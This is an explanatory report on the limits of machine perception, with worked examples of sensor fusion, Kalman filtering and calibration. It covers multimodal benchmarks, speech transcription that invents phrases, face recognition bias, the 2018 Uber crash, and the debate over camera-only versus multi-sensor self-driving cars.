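*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and impossible or abnormal pictures. People averaged 93.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.2%. But a text-only model scored 88% on the questions about illusory motion without seeing the pictures, so those questions are a poor measure of vision. The questions about abnormal pictures are more informative, and on those people scored 87% and Gemini 3 Pro about 44%.

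Speech systems have a similar problem. During a pause, Whisper has little sound to work from and may fill the gap with likely words. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in some way, such as by referring to violence. They occurred more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. The word error rate can stay low despite a few invented sentences, because they add little to the total. Lebryk and colleagues' 2026 test with silenced numbers showed that the problem persists.

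### Faces and feelings

The plan's fourth request was for better perception of people. Face recognition is the most mature form of this. The software converts two photos into lists of numbers and reports a match if the lists are similar enough. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial software on searches of a large database, the best software failed to find the right person about 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

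Average error rates in face recognition hid large differences between demographic groups. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms. For many of them, the chance of wrongly matching two people varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between groups, and it was often highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. Several algorithms developed in China did not have this higher error rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data was a large part of the cause. Some of the most accurate algorithms had only small differences between groups, so large differences are not inevitable.

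Testers can check whether a system has identified someone correctly, but there is often no right answer to check for emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that a scowl means anger or a smile means happiness. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when concentrating or confused. On this view, software can detect a scowl but can't reliably infer anger from it.

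Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) provided the best evidence for the other side in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. They used neural networks to examine six million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to go with similar situations, such as weddings or fireworks, across world regions. However, English-speaking raters had labelled the expressions used to train the network. The finding is also compatible with Barrett and colleagues' objection, because an expression can be more common at weddings everywhere and still be a poor guide to what one guest feels. Their objection matters more here, since a machine that works with people needs to get the individual right.

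People learn much from context that a face alone doesn't show, but models still use context poorly. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked people and 25 models questions about photos and videos that people can answer from everyday experience, such as why someone stopped running after a bus. On the social questions, people scored 89.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 46.1%. Social questions were the weakest area for 21 of the models. Guo and colleagues cautioned that questions about feelings and intentions measure agreement with their annotators, who might share cultural assumptions, rather than what the people shown actually felt or intended.

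### Is the limit seeing or reasoning?

On the full 522-question test, people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Without the pictures, Astra scored 6.6%, so it was using them. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 failed answers to misperceiving what was visible, such as which way a person was facing, 41% to failing to infer what the scene implied, and only 5% to faulty logic after the model had the facts right.

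The apparently clear finding that perception is to blame is affected by how the questions were chosen. Questions that needed calculation or specialist knowledge were excluded, which keeps the share of failures attributed to logic low. Questions that a close-up of the picture would settle were also excluded. In addition, many people would classify working out what a scene implies as reasoning. However, the "implied" group includes the largest single cause, missing a decisive visual cue, which accounts for 21% of failures. If that cause counts as perception, perception's share rises to 74%.

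Guo and colleagues gave four models software that let them crop, zoom and look again. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2% to 57.7%, but it used over 42,000 tokens of reasoning per question. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. Letting a model reason for longer was less dependable and sometimes lowered its score. On questions about what had happened before a scene, Astra lost 14 points when its reasoning setting was raised one level.

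Physics problems allow a cleaner separation, because someone can write down everything in a diagram. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, gave models the same problems with no diagram, with the diagram, and with a description written by a person. These are the physics results for two of them:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 33.2% | 36.0% |
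| Question and diagram | 44.0% | 39.2% |
| Question and human description | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Share of problems failed with the diagram but solved with the description | 61% | 7% |

Gemini could do much of the physics once it had the right facts. Maverick mostly couldn't, and the description lowered its overall score slightly, so it must have failed some problems it had solved from the diagram. Both models date from 2025. If the pattern holds, perception becomes the bottleneck as reasoning improves, and the strongest current models should be more like Gemini than Maverick.

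Machine perception also falls short on tests that need hardly any reasoning. In *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 67.3 out of 100 on tasks such as tracing a tangled line and reading a clock, while three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3. Three children are a tiny sample, but the 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance when the children found the tasks so easy.

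On everyday scenes, perception probably limits today's best models more than reasoning does, although even Gemini failed more than a third of the physics problems when given a correct description. Cropping and zooming fix only some perceptual errors. In Guo and colleagues' test, they cut the number of missed cues from 154 to 110. But enlarging a flat image adds no information about distance, and the number of cases where a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely changed, from 102 to 101.

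## How do systems combine sensors and keep track of their own uncertainty?

A flat image contains little direct information about distance, so most driverless cars carry other sensors that measure it. The software has to calculate how much weight to give each sensor, especially when their readings conflict.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records colour and fine detail, which software needs to read a sign or tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. But an adult 1.8 metres tall at 40 metres appears the same height in the image as a child 1.35 metres tall at 30 metres, so software must estimate distance from context or a second camera. Darkness, glare and dirt degrade the image.

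Lidar measures distance accurately, by day or night, by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their reflections. A reflection from an object 42 metres away returns after 280 billionths of a second. The measurements are sparse, though. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a 32-line lidar, fewer than 5% of the features in the camera images could be matched to a lidar point. Fog, rain and snow also weaken the reflections.

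Radar works by timing the echoes of radio waves, which get through fog much better than light does. It can also measure how fast an object is approaching from the shift in an echo's frequency, whereas cameras and most lidars need several readings to work that out. Radar is poor at outlining shapes, and echoes that bounce off several surfaces can look like objects that aren't there.

The lidar on a test car that Uber ran in 2018 had a range of over 100 metres, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's radar reached 180 metres in a beam 20 degrees wide, but only 65 metres when scanning 90 degrees. Its cameras had no fixed range, because the distance at which they could detect an object depended on its size and visibility. Newer sensors reach further, but the trade-off between range and width remains.

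### Weighting two readings

Suppose a camera system estimates that a pedestrian is 40 metres away, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a lidar system estimates 42 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The standard deviation describes the typical size of an error. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them are smaller than one standard deviation. The variance is the standard deviation squared.

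A simple way to fuse the readings is a weighted average, with weight w on the camera and 1 − w on the lidar. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the result is w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two deviations. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

A system can combine two distance readings by weighting each by one divided by its variance. If a camera measures 40 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a lidar measures 42 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the camera's weight is 1/4 = 0.25 and the lidar's is 1/0.25 = 4. The fused distance is (0.25 × 40 + 4 × 42) / 4.25, or 41.9 metres. The fused variance is 1/4.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49 metres, slightly lower than the lidar's alone.

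If the camera software wrongly reports a deviation of 0.5 metres, both readings get equal weight, and the fused distance is 41 metres with a stated deviation of 0.35 metres. If the pedestrian is really 42 metres away, the estimate is off by nearly three stated deviations, which should happen only about once in 200 times. Because the camera is overconfident, the fused estimate appears more accurate than the lidar alone, but its actual deviation is 1.03 metres, twice the lidar's.

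The formula also fails when errors are not independent. If the same fog degrades both sensors, their errors may coincide, and the calculated deviation will be too small.

### Keeping the estimate up to date

The car and the pedestrian keep moving, so each estimate soon goes out of date. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, handles this by alternating between two steps.

The filter first predicts the new distance. If the car approaches a stationary pedestrian at 10 metres a second, the distance should fall from 41.88 metres to 40.88 in a tenth of a second. Neither the car's speed nor the pedestrian's is known exactly, so the filter adds some variance, say 0.09, which raises the total from 0.235 to 0.325.

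The second step is to update the prediction with a new reading. Say the lidar now gives 40.50 metres, with a variance of 0.25. The filter divides the predicted variance by the sum of the two variances to get the gain, here 0.325/0.575 = 0.565. It then moves the prediction that fraction of the way towards the reading:

40.88 + 0.565 × (40.50 − 40.88) = 40.67 metres

The new variance is (1 − 0.565) × 0.325, or 0.141, which gives a standard deviation of 0.38 metres. The update is the same weighted average as before, with the prediction in place of one of the sensors. A full filter tracks position and velocity together, so it can estimate speed from a series of positions even when no sensor measures speed.

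Trackers also use the deviation to decide which reading belongs to which object, for instance by ignoring readings more than three deviations from the prediction. If the stated deviation is too small, the tracker will throw away correct readings and can lose track of the pedestrian.

### Letting a network do the fusing

These formulas combine measurements of the same kind, such as two distances. An image and a cloud of lidar points are harder to combine. One older approach attached camera features to lidar points, which discarded most of the image. Liu and colleagues instead converted both to a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground around the car.

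Placing lidar data on the grid is easy because each point already has a position. For the cameras, the network predicts a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres, for every small region of the image. If it assigns 70% to 40 metres and 30% to 45 metres, the grid squares at those distances receive 70% and 30% of the feature's strength. The fused map therefore includes the uncertainty in the camera's distance estimates. A convolutional network then combines the lidar and camera grids and corrects small misalignments, and a final stage marks the objects.

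Liu and colleagues tested BEVFusion on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when software misses objects or reports false ones. BEVFusion scored 70.2, compared with 60.3 for a leading lidar-only detector and 44.5 for a camera-only one. In rain, adding cameras raised the score from 59.2 to 69.9. The lidar-only detector scored 62.8 by day but 35.4 at night. Lidar doesn't need daylight, so the night recordings were probably harder in ways other than darkness.

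Networks trained with both camera and lidar can come to depend on having both. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that fusion in a shared bird's-eye view loses much of its accuracy when data from either sensor is missing or corrupted. The loss depends on which sensor fails. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a clean lidar largely made up for a blocked camera. Repairs to existing systems have brought modest gains. The add-on in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) improved results by 1.2% when cameras dropped out and 4.4% in low light.

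Newer systems estimate how much to trust each sensor at each moment. The detector in *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) has one branch that uses the camera, one that uses the lidar and one that uses both. A router picks a branch for each object based on the overall conditions and the data around that object. It can use the camera for a distant pedestrian with few lidar points and the lidar for a nearby car. During training, the researchers degraded one sensor and taught the router to prefer the other. SARFusion scored 72.5 on nuScenes, only half a point above the best older system in the comparison. It also did best in tests of fog, snow, rain and strong sunlight.

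Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, found the same danger as in the arithmetic above in real-world bad weather. When they added a camera to two detectors that already used lidar and radar, it helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made the results worse.

The team built a map that gives each part of the camera image a reliability between 0 and 1. Nobody had labelled reliability pixel by pixel, so they labelled whole images as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked. They used the clean and fully blocked images to train the system to judge how well the camera features matched the lidar and radar features at the same place. They then used those match scores as training labels for the map. At a reliability of 0, the system keeps only 20% of the camera signal's strength. The system scored up to 7.4 points higher than lidar and radar alone.

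### Can the stated confidence be trusted?

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of the objects it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should be labelled correctly. For distances, about 68% of the true values should fall within one stated standard deviation of the estimate. For the overconfident camera above, only about 20% would.

Uncertainty has two sources, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains however much the network trains. For example, a pedestrian who fills six pixels is hard for anyone to identify. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training examples, as when the network first encounters a kangaroo, and more training data can reduce it.

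One way to estimate both noise and model uncertainty is to train several networks separately and compare their outputs. Suppose two networks each output a standard deviation of 1 metre, but one estimates 38 metres and the other 42. The average of their output variances, 1, represents noise. The variance between their estimates, 4, represents model uncertainty. The total variance is 5, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres. This method can still fail if the networks learned the same mistake from the same data.

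Engineers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose software makes 600 detections at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points. A low error doesn't make a system useful. If half of all shapes are people, software that assigns every shape a 50% chance of being a person has an error of zero, even though it can't distinguish people from other objects.

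Temperature scaling can reduce a network's overconfidence with little computation. Engineers divide the network's raw scores by a temperature, as in CLIP, but choose its value after training to fit held-out examples. With raw scores of 3 for "person" and 1 for "post", the probability of a person is 88% without scaling. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 73%. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the network's accuracy stays the same. However, a temperature chosen on clear days may be wrong in fog.

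Conformal prediction produces a range of values or a list of labels that is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. For example, engineers can record how far off the software's distance estimate was in each of 99 held-out cases. For 90% coverage, they sort the errors and use the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If it is 1.3 metres, the software reports every new distance as its estimate plus or minus 1.3 metres.

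If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the others. This holds even if the network is bad, though a bad network will produce ranges too wide to be useful.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones, so a distribution shift such as sudden fog can break it. Ninety-nine consecutive frames of one video are also a poor substitute for 99 separate situations. Because the 90% is an average, coverage could be 95% for cars and 60% for cyclists, so engineers need to check each group.

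### How a car lost track of a pedestrian

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Uber's test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did next:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
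| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Each time, its prediction therefore failed to account for a woman's steady walk across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it didn't assume a destination even for pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk.

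The lost seconds mattered because the car still had room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software changed the label to "bicycle" and discarded the history again. The car was nearly 50 metres away and, at 45 mph and within the software's own limits on braking, needed about 42 metres to stop.

Other parts of the system also failed. When the software finally recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The software was also not designed to brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the NTSB criticised its safety culture.

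Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Keeping the history fixes one fault, but to carry the uncertainty all the way through, as the 2016 plan called for, the software would also have to pass on the probability of each possible label. Suppose a shape has a 50% chance of being a vehicle, 30% a bicycle and 20% a pedestrian, and the chances of each crossing the car's path are 5%, 10% and 80% respectively. The overall risk is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 80, or 21.5%. A planner that receives only the most likely label, "vehicle", uses a risk of 5% and may not slow down.

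RAF and SARFusion, two object detectors from 2026, estimate reliability to improve their detections. RAF passes a graded reliability estimate from the camera to the fusion stage. SARFusion's router calculates a probability for each of its three branches but then uses only the highest, so a slight preference has the same effect as near-certainty. A tracker or planner also needs a calibrated uncertainty for each detected object.

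### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that extra sensors reduce safety because the software has to choose between conflicting readings. Cameras are also cheap, and people drive mainly by sight.

Park and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since a badly weighted camera made detection worse. But a conflict between sensors is also useful information, and when the weights are right, the formula above never makes a fused estimate worse than its best input. A second camera adds less protection than a radar would, because glare or fog can affect every camera that faces it. The case for using several sensors therefore depends on their failing in different conditions and on software that detects these failures.

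In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how Tesla's system handles such conditions, after four crashes in glare, fog or dust. It widened the inquiry in March 2026 to cover about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. In some, it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

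NHTSA is still investigating these concerns and has not found that the cars are defective. The concerns suggest that the software failed at both perception and self-monitoring, because it apparently didn't detect how little the cameras could see. But nine crashes without mileage figures or a comparison group can't show that radar would have prevented them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for some of the missing evidence, including mileage and how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

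Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras, lidar and radar. By Waymo's own count, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

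This is strong evidence that the whole service is safer than human driving on the roads it uses, but weaker evidence for any particular set of sensors, because the crash rate also depends on maps, cautious planning, the choice of roads and remote staff who help cars in difficulty. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that frequent changes to the software and vehicles also make it harder to draw firm conclusions.

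On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state had already restricted the service after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrections had not prevented more.

The car that tried to get around the police had presumably detected them. It seems to have failed to recognize what they were doing, which a longer-range lidar would not fix. The construction incidents are harder to classify because the cars may have missed the cones and signs, or detected them and still planned a route through.

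Tests that add or remove a sensor on the same recordings are more informative about the dispute over sensors than comparisons between Tesla and Waymo. Those comparisons can't settle it, because a human driver supervises a Tesla using FSD, while a Waymo has an empty driver's seat. In the sensor tests, lidar and radar usually improve detection, and the best results in bad weather come from systems that also estimate which readings to trust. This is good evidence that cameras alone give a car a less reliable picture of its surroundings, but it doesn't show that a camera-only car could never drive safely.
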